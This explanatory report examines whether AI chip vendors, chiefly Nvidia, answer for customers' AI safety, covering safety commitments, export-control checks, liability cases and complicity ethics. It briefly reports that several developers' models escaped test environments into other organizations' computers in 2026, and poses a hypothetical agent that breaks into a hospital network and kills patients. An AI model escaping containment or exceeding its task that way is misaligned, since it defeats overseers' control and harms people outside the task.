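# Should AI chip vendors answer for the safety of their customers?

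## AI chip vendors and their safety promises so far

AI chip vendors design and sell AI accelerators, processors made for training and running AI models. Nvidia is by far the largest. AMD and Intel sell competing accelerators, Broadcom designs custom ones with large customers, and Google and Amazon develop their own. Developers train nearly every advanced AI model in data centers full of these chips. Since 2023, the companies that train the models have published a series of promises about how carefully they will train them, while the vendors have promised much less. This gap drew more attention in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organizations' computers.

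### From foundry to model

The supply chain starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry for most leading accelerators. The chip vendor supplies the design, buys the finished chips and adds the software that makes them usable, such as Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the accelerators into racks. Cloud providers buy the racks, house and power them, and rent them out. The biggest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer providers called "neoclouds", of which CoreWeave is the best known, rent out mainly AI accelerators. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are last in the chain, and many of them rent most of the computing power (compute) they train on.

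| Company | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The chip design and the size of the order | Whose chips it makes |
| Chip vendor | Its direct buyers, their order volumes, often the layout of the largest clusters | Who gets chips and when, and with what software and support |
| Server maker | The buyer and the delivery address | Whether it ships |
| Cloud provider | Who holds the account, how many accelerators they use and for how long | Access, which it can cut off at once |
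| Model developer | Training data, test results, the model's behavior | Whether to train, hold back or release |

Companies further down the supply chain know more about safety than chip vendors do. A vendor knows who bought its chips and how many, but it usually doesn't know whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities, or what the tests found. A vendor also has less control after delivery. A cloud provider can close a customer's account, but a vendor that has already shipped its chips can withhold only the next order, or updates and support for the last one.

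In its sustainability report for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia describes AI as a five-layer cake: energy, chips and systems, infrastructure, models, and applications. Several companies work in more than one layer. Google designs TPU accelerators, rents them out through its cloud, and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon does the same with its Trainium chips and Nova models. Nvidia also trains its own models, including the Nemotron family. So when one of these companies signs a safety commitment, it matters which of its businesses the commitment covers.

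### What a responsible scaling policy is

The most developed kind of safety commitment is the responsible scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" models are the most capable ones). A developer defines dangerous levels of ability in advance, tests its models for them, and commits to predetermined safeguards or a pause if a model reaches one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. In May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4, its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with a basic scientific education who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but under the policy, failing to rule it out was enough to require stronger safeguards. The company therefore released the model with stronger protection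 against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and extra filters against questions about such weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy more than once. A chip vendor cannot simply copy the policy, partly because it depends on tests that require access to the model.

In May 2024, other developers agreed at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised to assess their models' risks at every stage, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

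### What the vendors have signed

Nvidia joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments after the first signatories in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organizations had signed up by February 7, 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named Nvidia as one of them, along with the American start-up Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

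Nvidia had already backed an earlier set of promises. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 12, 2023) listed it beside Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, an article on the company's blog, gave examples of the commitments: testing AI products before deployment, protecting models against hackers and disloyal insiders, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Testing an accelerator reveals nothing about the model that a customer will train on it, even if "AI products" is stretched to include accelerators. On the same day Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified before a Senate subcommittee. By Finkle's account, he said that developers should set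 limits on their models and that checking exceptionally large models was a natural job for regulators, which left chip vendors with no part in either task.

Nvidia's fullest statement of its safety commitments is its frontier safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). It describes a two-stage procedure that applies from August 2025. In the first stage, staff rate a planned model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities, and how far it acts without human approval, and the highest rating counts. A tool for shops rates low, and anything for defense gets at least a 4. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities gets a 5, which means that an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve the detailed assessment.

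In that second stage, engineers score every hazard by the formula

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher scores for hazards that are harder to detect or less predictable, and the result lies between 1 and 64. In Simkin and colleagues' worked example, a model that could spread disinformation starts at 49. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark to the output lower its score to 5. They grant that the exact number gives little insight by itself, and use it to compare models and kinds of risk.

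The framework applies to models that Nvidia builds or offers. Simkin and colleagues write that the company is not developing any frontier models, which they define as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. So when the framework took effect, the part meant for the most dangerous systems did not apply to anything at Nvidia, while Nvidia's customers were competing to build such systems.

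The framework contains most of the tools that critics would like vendors to use on chip buyers. Simkin and colleagues list "know your customer" checks on heavy users of Nvidia's models, license terms that forbid certain applications, reduced access when misuse is discovered and, as a last resort, taking a model off the market. None of these measures applies to a buyer of ten thousand accelerators. The reason is at least partly practical. When Nvidia runs a model on its own servers, it handles every request and can refuse the next one. They acknowledge that they have fewer ways to reduce risk once a customer can download a model, and an accelerator in somebody else's data center is in much the same position. But this does not explain the lack of checks before the sale or of license terms for chip buyers.

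The paper also favors its three criteria over "compute thresholds", rules that treat a model as risky once its training has used more than a set amount of computing. This preference is convenient for a company that sells compute, but it is defensible, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The criteria also leave out the one measure of risk that a chip vendor has some information of its own about.

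The most recent document with Nvidia's name on it is a safety accord dated September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, signed it at the White House alongside President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a means of enforcement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, the text includes the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".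 On a plain reading, that makes Nvidia answerable for its own technology and leaves each customer answerable for its own models, even though Nvidia's largest customers signed the same accord.

AMD, Intel and Broadcom signed neither White House document and did not join the Seoul commitments, and no frontier safety framework from any of the three has come to light. The fact that they don't train frontier models doesn't seem enough to explain this, since Nvidia says it doesn't either and has still made such promises. Google and Amazon signed in 2023 and in Seoul, but as developers. Their promises cover their own models, not those that outside customers train on rented TPU or Trainium chips.

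The only vendor statement that addresses the safety of customers' work came in an interview. In October 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he answered, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He added that Nvidia would talk to the company first, that "we don't run other people's companies", and that there is a limit to the judgment Nvidia applies to the use of a general-purpose technology. He also thought the current level of concern about AI was unwarranted. His answer matters because it concedes that a vendor may refuse a lawful buyer on safety grounds, but it is a weak commitment. Huang did not define "unsafe", say who would decide, or give customers a standard to meet. The same article reported a more concrete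 pledge of US$250 million over five years for British research on AI safety, which Nvidia will provide as time on advanced computers. The pledge places no safety requirements on Nvidia's customers.

### Blame, liability and assigned tasks

Much of the disagreement about vendors comes from the word "responsible", which has at least three meanings here.

Answering for a customer's safety can mean being to blame if the customer's model does serious harm. Blame usually depends on what the vendor knew or should have known and what it could have done, so the columns of the table above matter a good deal. A vendor that sold to a buyer with no visible warning signs is in a different position from one whose engineers helped plan the cluster and heard about the customer's shortcuts.

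Answering for safety can mean being legally liable, or open to a lawsuit or prosecution. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that Huang cited developers' civil and criminal liability over rogue AI agents, while calling the fears about the leading laboratories a distraction. The law is unsettled even for developers. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a warning from Anthropic to investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harms from chatbots. Both examples involve the company whose model was in use, and a claim against a chip vendor would have to reach at least one step further back in the supply chain.

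To "answer for" safety can also mean to be *assigned a task*, which is the sense used in the White House accord. People are often given a task without being to blame for the problem behind it. Employers in many countries withhold income tax from wages because the money passes through their hands, and they are not considered at fault for tax evasion. Vendors could be given a task on the same reasoning, so showing that a vendor is blameless does not settle whether it should check its customers.

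### Security and safety

In this report, *security* concerns who gets the chips, including whether they reach a forbidden military or pass from an approved buyer to a smuggler. *Safety* concerns how carefully any buyer builds and uses AI. A company can pass every security check and still train recklessly, and a careful laboratory can be in a country to which the law forbids sales. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all lawful users of advanced chips when their models got out of test environments, so checking where the chips were would not have prevented those incidents.

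Vendors' promises on security have become far more specific than their promises on safety. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neocloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center processors. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment, and it is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. These measures are a response to export controls, the laws that require a license to send certain goods to certain countries and buyers. But they show that Nvidia can attach a condition to its business with a whole class of customers, explain what the condition requires, and make an executive accountable for it. It has done nothing comparable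 about how those customers test their models.

Views on what more a vendor owes, if anything, fall roughly into four camps. Some hold that a vendor should obey the law, including export controls, and leave everything else to legislators and its customers. Others want it to carry out customer due diligence, checking who a buyer is, who owns it and what it intends to do with the chips, and to turn away buyers who fail. A more modest proposal is that vendors should keep records of where large amounts of compute are and share them with governments or independent bodies, which can then make the judgments that vendors are badly placed to make. The most demanding proposal is the conditional sale, in which a developer gets chips only if it accepts and keeps safety commitments.

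## The view that a vendor's duty ends with obeying the law

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the US Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on export controls and the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". He described a global compliance team that evaluates possible sales and looks for red flags. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, also began with the duty to obey the law, but then asked whether companies could be trusted without "perpetual oversight", as Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

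Huang was talking about exports, which are a security matter. People who don't want vendors to take on any responsibility for safety can rely on the same division of labor. But export law places many requirements on vendors, while the main AI safety laws place almost none on them as sellers of chips. A vendor whose only duty is to obey the law therefore has almost no duty concerning its customers' safety. Huang doesn't quite hold this view himself, since he had told Bloomberg in October that he would cut off an irresponsible developer. The strict version is more consistent than his position, and there are good arguments for it.

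### The argument for stopping at the law

An accelerator does arithmetic, so the same type of chip is useful to drug companies, weather services and laboratories trying to build the world's most capable AI. According to Nvidia's latest sustainability report, for example, Eli Lilly runs more than 1,000 of its Blackwell Ultra processors for medical research, and scientists at UC Santa Cruz use Nvidia hardware to map coastal flooding. A buyer can also change its plans after delivery. In a human rights policy that it has since revised, Nvidia wrote that it could not vet and restrict every future use of a general-purpose system containing its processors, because computers are reprogrammable.

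If the chip has no fixed use, the buyer decides how to use it. After a chip is delivered and before any harm occurs, the developer decides what data to train on, which tests to run and whether to release the result. Huang closes his letter in the sustainability report by saying that AI is a tool and that what matters most is what people choose to build with it.

A vendor that decided who may build advanced AI, and on what terms, would be exercising a power that nobody gave it. Democracies normally leave such decisions to people whom voters can remove. Nvidia is so much the largest vendor that its refusal to sell could come close to a ban. A government that refuses a license usually has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge in court, whereas a vendor can turn down an order without explanation and may have private motives, such as protecting a favored customer from competition.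 Milton Friedman made the general form of this argument in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He wrote that an executive who spends the company's money on public goals is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, although nobody elected him to do either.

Vendors are also poorly placed to judge how safely their customers work. Even Anthropic could not determine how dangerous its own Claude Opus 4 was, and a chip vendor's account managers would presumably do worse. They might refuse careful developers that explain themselves badly and approve careless ones with good public relations.

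Nvidia's terms put this argument into practice. The standard notice in its product documentation makes the customer solely responsible for deciding whether a product suits the planned application and for testing it there. Anyone who puts an Nvidia product into equipment whose failure could injure people does so at their own risk. Nvidia (2024) told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks companies' conduct, that its products are "general purpose platforms", that customers must follow US law, including the export rules on end use, and that it acts when it discovers a breach. Under its older human rights policy, Nvidia "requires" customers to follow export law and checks all of them against the US government's lists of restricted parties, but it "expects" them to respect human rights. A customer that breaks export law can lose its supply, while the policy states no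 consequence for failing to respect human rights.

### Testing the premises

A single accelerator is a general-purpose chip, but what the largest customers buy is less so. In its sustainability report, Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin platform as one giant supercomputer "built to power every phase of AI", and explains that developing modern AI takes data centers in which hundreds of thousands of processors work as a single machine. The vendor knows that a company ordering one of these will train or run large models on it. The vendor can reply that training a large model is lawful and often valuable, and that it can't tell from the size of the order whether the buyer will test the model properly. That seems right to me about the order itself, but a vendor often learns more than the order shows.

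The claim that the buyer alone chooses the use also needs qualifying, because a vendor can write limits on use into its terms. At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the driver license for its cheaper GeForce graphics cards to forbid running them in data centers, except for blockchain processing. The change steered professional buyers toward more expensive chips. The best reply is that this limit needed almost no judgment, because a card is either in a data center or not, while a ban on training unsafe models would require somebody to decide, case by case, what "unsafe" means.

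The argument from democratic legitimacy is the strongest of the four. One objection to it is that Nvidia already chooses among lawful buyers. When chips are scarce, it decides who gets them first, and a late delivery can put a developer behind its competitors. Nvidia has this power whether it uses it on commercial or safety grounds. Defenders of the view can answer that everyone expects a company to choose on commercial grounds, while a dominant supplier's opinion about who is responsible enough to build AI is a political judgment. This answer is somewhat persuasive in Nvidia's case but much less so for a small vendor, because a developer it refused could buy from other sellers.

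Friedman also supports this view less than he seems to. He wanted executives to make money while conforming to society's basic rules, including those embodied in ethical custom as well as in law. A vendor that follows him must therefore consider custom too. The vendor can correctly reply that no custom yet exists about selling chips to careless AI developers, but that reply will no longer hold if one develops.

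The view is also harder to defend where nobody elected the government, because elections then can't justify obeying it. Nvidia's policy, as collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), includes a commitment to follow the laws of the countries where the company operates. A vendor can fall back on American export law, which covers many sales to undemocratic countries, but that law is mainly about security and doesn't address carelessness by a buyer in a permitted country. Vendors also help to shape the rules they promise to obey. In a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website, for instance, Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of lobbying against a chip export bill.

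Nvidia has no special expertise in labor inspection, but it still sets standards for its suppliers and relies on outside auditors to check their factories. Since 2016, its master agreements with suppliers have required compliance with the code of conduct of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group. Nvidia reports that it reviewed audits for 93% of its strategic suppliers over two years, and that it has adjusted its business with suppliers that fell short of its minimum requirements. It expects suppliers to meet or exceed the law, while its human rights section offers customers responsible design and tools for making products safer.

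Two differences between suppliers and customers support the vendor's position. Factory auditors work from a mature standard on things like working hours and recruitment fees, whereas specialists still disagree about what counts as a sufficient safety test for a frontier model. And an audit of a developer would expose research secrets to the vendor, which trains competing models. An independent auditor could deal with the second problem. The first is harder, but a vendor could still notice that a customer has published no safety policy.

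### What AI safety laws require of chip vendors

If a vendor need only obey the law, its duties depend on whom the law covers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its safety duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and lighter ones on businesses that deploy, import or distribute AI systems. A provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act comes nearest to component makers in a rule on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Companies that supply components for these systems must agree in writing with the provider on the information it needs. It is doubtful that an accelerator in a distant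 data center counts as such a component, and even if it did, the rule would only require the vendor to explain its own product.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law places no duties on companies for selling chips. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, but it would not have bound chip vendors.

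These laws apply to Nvidia when it acts as a developer. It says several general-purpose models it published in fiscal year 2026 comply with the AI Act's transparency requirements. But a vendor that trains no models has no duties under either law, no matter how much compute it sells or to whom. This is odd, because both laws use compute to decide which developers to regulate, and the vendor is one of the few parties with independent knowledge of who has a lot of it.

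Supporters of the compliance view can argue that legislators considered the supply chain and gave the duty to developers, and that vendors should respect that choice. California's history lends this some support, since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would also have placed a duty further up the chain. But the veto is weak evidence for a general rule. Newsom objected mostly to which models the bill covered, and a legislature that assigns a duty to one company does not excuse the others by doing so.

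### When courts hold a supplier liable

A vendor that breaks no statute might still have to pay for harm its customer causes. In American law, the usual basis for such a claim is "aiding and abetting", which makes a helper liable for someone else's wrong. Three recent Supreme Court cases show how much a plaintiff has to prove.

The first case arose from an ISIS member's attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who was killed there, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It read the statute to require "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The complaint alleged that the companies knew ISIS was among their users and did little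 about it, but this was not enough. When a complaint is essentially about a company's failure to act, plaintiffs need a strong showing of both assistance and guilty knowledge, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

*Taamneh* favors chip vendors, with two complications. The first is that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a helper who gives more aid needs less knowledge to be liable, and the reverse, as Tomaszewski explains in an analysis for the Charity & Security Network. A vendor gives a developer far more help than Twitter gave the gunman, since the model couldn't exist without the chips, so a plaintiff might need less proof of knowledge. The vendor would answer that its chips assisted the training and not the negligence, because the developer would have skipped its tests on anyone's hardware. I think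 courts would be receptive to this, because the test in *Taamneh* is whether the defendant helped with the wrong itself. The second complication is that the ruling may not reach very far. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a concurrence that it was narrow, as the law firm Akerman notes, and the Court itself left room for cases in which a supplier sells unusually dangerous goods.

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to drug cartels' buyers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. An ordinary merchant isn't liable for every crime that buyers commit with its goods, even if it knows that some buyers will misuse them. To be liable, the merchant has to promote the crime and make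 it "his own", according to the opinion as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the defendant in *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order drug company. It had shipped a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, when an average practice needed a few hundred a year, and had encouraged him with bulk discounts. The size of his orders showed that he was dealing in drugs. A huge order for accelerators doesn't show that an AI developer is reckless, because careful developers place huge orders too. A vendor would be in more trouble if it heard from a customer's engineers that the customer had dropped its safety tests, and the vendor then offered faster delivery.

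The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting to fit an exception. The ruling rests on that immunity but does not make it absolute, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out. Congress has given chip vendors no such immunity, so someone injured by a customer's model could sue the vendor for ordinary negligence, which doesn't require proof that the vendor took part in anyone's wrongdoing. The plaintiff would still have to persuade a court that a vendor owes strangers a duty to check its customers, and that the developer's own decisions did not break the chain of causation. The vendor would have the stronger argument on both points today, though no court has settled either one for AI.

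In the third case, the alleged help was much closer to the harm. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses, accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that police used to find, arrest and torture them. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, the complaint alleged that Cisco had tailored the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, repeated the government's propaganda in its internal files, and kept upgrading the system from San Jose. In June 2026, a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of the claims under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 (*Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, 2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law, because that power belongs to Congress. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does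 not cover people who merely aid torture, and Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result on this point. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* notes that only three historically recognized claims survive under the Alien Tort Statute, concerning safe conducts, ambassadors and piracy.

Barrett did not decide whether Cisco's alleged conduct was culpable, and she wrote that the political branches might provide redress. The case is awkward for the view that a vendor's duty ends with obeying the law. If the allegations were true, Cisco knowingly built a tool for persecution, yet the victims could recover nothing under two of the main statutes for such lawsuits. Hardly anyone would conclude that Cisco had therefore done its duty. The vendor's best reply is to concede that knowingly helping with torture is wrong whatever the statutes provide, but to argue that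 a duty not to join in a wrong doesn't require a seller of standard chips to investigate whether lawful customers are careful.

### Complicity

Philosophers who write about complicity ask when helping with an act becomes taking part in it, regardless of what a court would award. An example helps explain their disagreements. Suppose a vendor sells 50,000 accelerators to a developer, which uses them to train an AI agent. The developer cuts its safety tests short to beat a rival to market. While working on an unrelated task, the agent breaks into a hospital network and disables it, and patients die.

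In *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally participate in a wrong others do, or a harm others cause, are accountable for it even if they made no difference to the outcome. His best-known example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircrews took part that almost none of them individually affected the result. Kutz bases accountability on the intention to do one's part in a common project. A vendor that fills an order from a catalog has no such intention, but one that invests in the developer, designs the cluster with it and celebrates the finished model as a joint achievement plausibly does. That vendor could reply that the joint project was building a model, and that the developer alone decided to skip the tests. But the aircrews didn't choose their target either, and Kutz still counts them as participants.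 The reply is stronger if the vendor neither knew about the shortcuts nor had reason to expect them.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), ask for less than a common project. On their account somebody can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose. They suggest a rough formula for how much blame this carries:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

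Responsibility covers how freely the helper acted and how much it knew. Badness is how bad the main wrong was, and contribution depends on factors such as how central the help was and how close it came to the harm. In the hospital case, badness is high, the contribution is central but distant, and shared purpose is zero because the vendor did not want anybody to skip tests. The result therefore depends on responsibility. If the vendor had no idea of the shortcuts, the first product is close to zero as well. If it did know, the result could be large even though it gained nothing from the negligence.

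This seems to reward vendors for not asking questions. Lepora and Goodin guard against that by counting what the helper should have known. The vendor can object that "should have known" presupposes a duty to find out, which is what is in dispute. It can also cite their view that complicity is a reason against acting that other reasons can outweigh. They discuss aid agencies that fed refugees from Rwanda in camps where the killers of the 1994 genocide took a share of the food. Leaving would have stopped the agencies from helping the killers, but it would also have cut off the refugees' food. A vendor can say, with some justification, that the same chips are used for cancer research, but this is a better defense of selling to hospitals and universities than of selling to the one developer that has stopped testing.

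### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer businesses a more practical standard, covering the state's duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to a remedy. The Principles are not binding law, but they reject the idea that a company's responsibility ends with legal compliance. The official commentary describes that responsibility as existing over and above national laws. Nvidia, the largest vendor, lists the Guiding Principles among those it supports and respects.

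Under Principle 13 the United Nations asks companies to avoid "causing or contributing to" harm through their own activities. It also asks them to try to prevent or reduce harm that is "directly linked" to their products by a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Principles, explained in a letter to the head of the International Labour Organization that each of these kinds of involvement carries a different responsibility (Ruggie (2016) was writing about labor rights in supply chains). Applied to the hospital case, the three look like this:

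| Involvement | What the vendor would have done | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Harmed the patients through its own activity, e.g. with a faulty chip in the hospital's equipment | Stop, and help to make good the harm |
| Contributing | Pushed or helped the developer to cut its tests, e.g. by offering early delivery for a faster launch | Stop, use its influence on the developer, and help to make good the harm |
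| Directly linked | Sold the chips that trained and ran the agent, and nothing more | Use its influence to prevent or reduce such harm, with no duty to compensate |

On the bare facts, the vendor did not cause the deaths, and it contributed to them only if it encouraged or enabled the shortcuts in some way beyond the sale. It is probably directly linked to them, because the agent ran on its product and the developer was its customer. The UN human rights office said in 2017, in advice about banks, that a company that knows of continuing harm through a client and does not take reasonable steps could eventually count as contributing to the harm rather than only being linked to it. A vendor that kept shipping after the accident without asking what the developer had changed would be moving toward contributing.

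The vendor's most serious objection is that a "direct link" has no obvious limit for general-purpose goods. The electricity company and the maker of the cooling system also sold the developer something it needed, and nobody expects them to review its safety tests. The terms are unclear enough that the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton and the consultancy Enodo Rights wrote a long discussion draft to define them, *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017). But under the Principles, a company with more influence over the other party is expected to do more. An electricity company that serves everyone in a region has little freedom to choose its customers, while a dominant vendor with a waiting list can at least ask developers questions, and some would answer.

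A vendor can also correctly point out that the Principles put the state's duty first. The commentary recommends that states use a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures, and warns them against assuming that businesses always prefer, or benefit from, state inaction. A vendor that wants legislators to make these decisions could therefore ask them for a rule about chip customers. Nvidia's human rights assessment in fiscal year 2025 already named "responsible product use" as one of the company's five most important risks, alongside minerals and factory conditions. Nvidia describes audits, deadlines and corrective plans for minerals and factories, whereas for product use it describes tools that customers are free to ignore.

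## The view that vendors should vet their customers

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's compliance team looks for red flags, a term from US export law. That law already requires vendors to learn a good deal about the companies they sell to. People who want vendors to vet customers for safety argue that since vendors already have to ask who owns a buyer and where the chips will run, they could also ask how the buyer tests its models. Some of the existing checks would carry over to safety much better than others.

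### "Knowledge" and "red flags"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. For some sales, the type of chip and the destination determine whether the vendor needs a license. Other rules apply only if the vendor has "knowledge" of some fact, such as that the buyer trains models for a foreign intelligence service. A vendor also breaks the law if it makes a sale knowing that it will lead to a violation.

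Knowledge in this sense can fall short of certainty. Since 1996, according to the corporate compliance blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the definition has included "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided facts it could have learned. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to hold sellers responsible for what they failed to notice, but the definition still doesn't include one. A vendor that honestly overlooks a warning sign is therefore less likely to be held responsible than one that notices the sign and ignores it.

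A red flag is an unusual circumstance suggesting that goods may be headed for a forbidden use, user or country. In its customer guidance, BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other examples are a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, or who turns down routine installation and training. A red flag isn't proof, but it obliges the seller to ask questions. Without a red flag, a seller can generally take its customer's word about who will use the goods and for what.

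### The checks on one order

Suppose that a cloud company in Japan, founded in 2024, asks Nvidia for 2,000 H200 accelerators to rent out. Exports of these chips to Japan don't generally need a license, so the sale is lawful unless the company's ownership, customers or plans make it unlawful. The customer guidance divides the vendor's task into six steps. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven red flags and seven checks that are specific to AI chips. ("Diversion" is the passing of goods from an approved buyer to a forbidden one.) Put together, they work like this:

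1. **Look for red flags.** This order has one from the start, because the company received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the US first restricted them. The vendor also looks for such things as a delivery address that is only a virtual office, an address close to that of a company on a government blacklist, or a data center without enough power and cooling to run the servers.
2. **Ask about them.** The vendor finds out who ultimately owns the company and whether its business fits the order. It asks for a signed certificate that names the end user and the intended use, and for a written statement from the data center that the user may operate there. Because the company rents out its chips, the vendor also asks whether any of its customers have their headquarters in China. BIS recommends a visit to the site, by the vendor or by an independent auditor, but does not require one.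 It advises extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. This order would need about 2.5.
3. **Don't "self-blind".** The vendor may not tell its sales staff to steer buyers away from discussing the end use. A policy of avoiding bad news usually makes the penalty worse.
4. **Pass the information up.** The law can treat what one employee knows as something the whole company knows, so a salesperson's doubts have to reach somebody senior who can stop the sale.
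5. **Weigh the answers.** If the company turns out to be a new business with Japanese owners, local customers and a suitable building, the vendor can go ahead.
6. **Otherwise stop, or ask the government.** A vendor that still has doubts must either drop the sale or send BIS the facts, usually as a license application, and wait.

BIS presents all this as guidance on how to follow the regulations. But a vendor that ships despite an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge of the violation.

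A seller can normally trust a customer unless something looks odd. For AI chips, the 2025 BIS guidance counts it as odd if a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or if it received some but its purchases rose significantly afterwards. Demand for accelerators has soared since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so few serious customers fall outside both descriptions, and in practice a careful vendor has to look into nearly all of them.

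### From the buyer to the buyer's customers

In 2026, BIS extended these checks further beyond the sale itself. Until January, it had presumed that it would refuse licenses to export accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review if the chip is slow enough and the vendor meets a list of conditions.

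"Slow enough" means, among other things, a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The South China Morning Post reports the same figure.

Several of the conditions have nothing to do with the buyer. The vendor must certify that the exports won't delay any American order. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau, measured by total TPP, also can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000. The cap limits China's computing power however careful or honest the buyers are.

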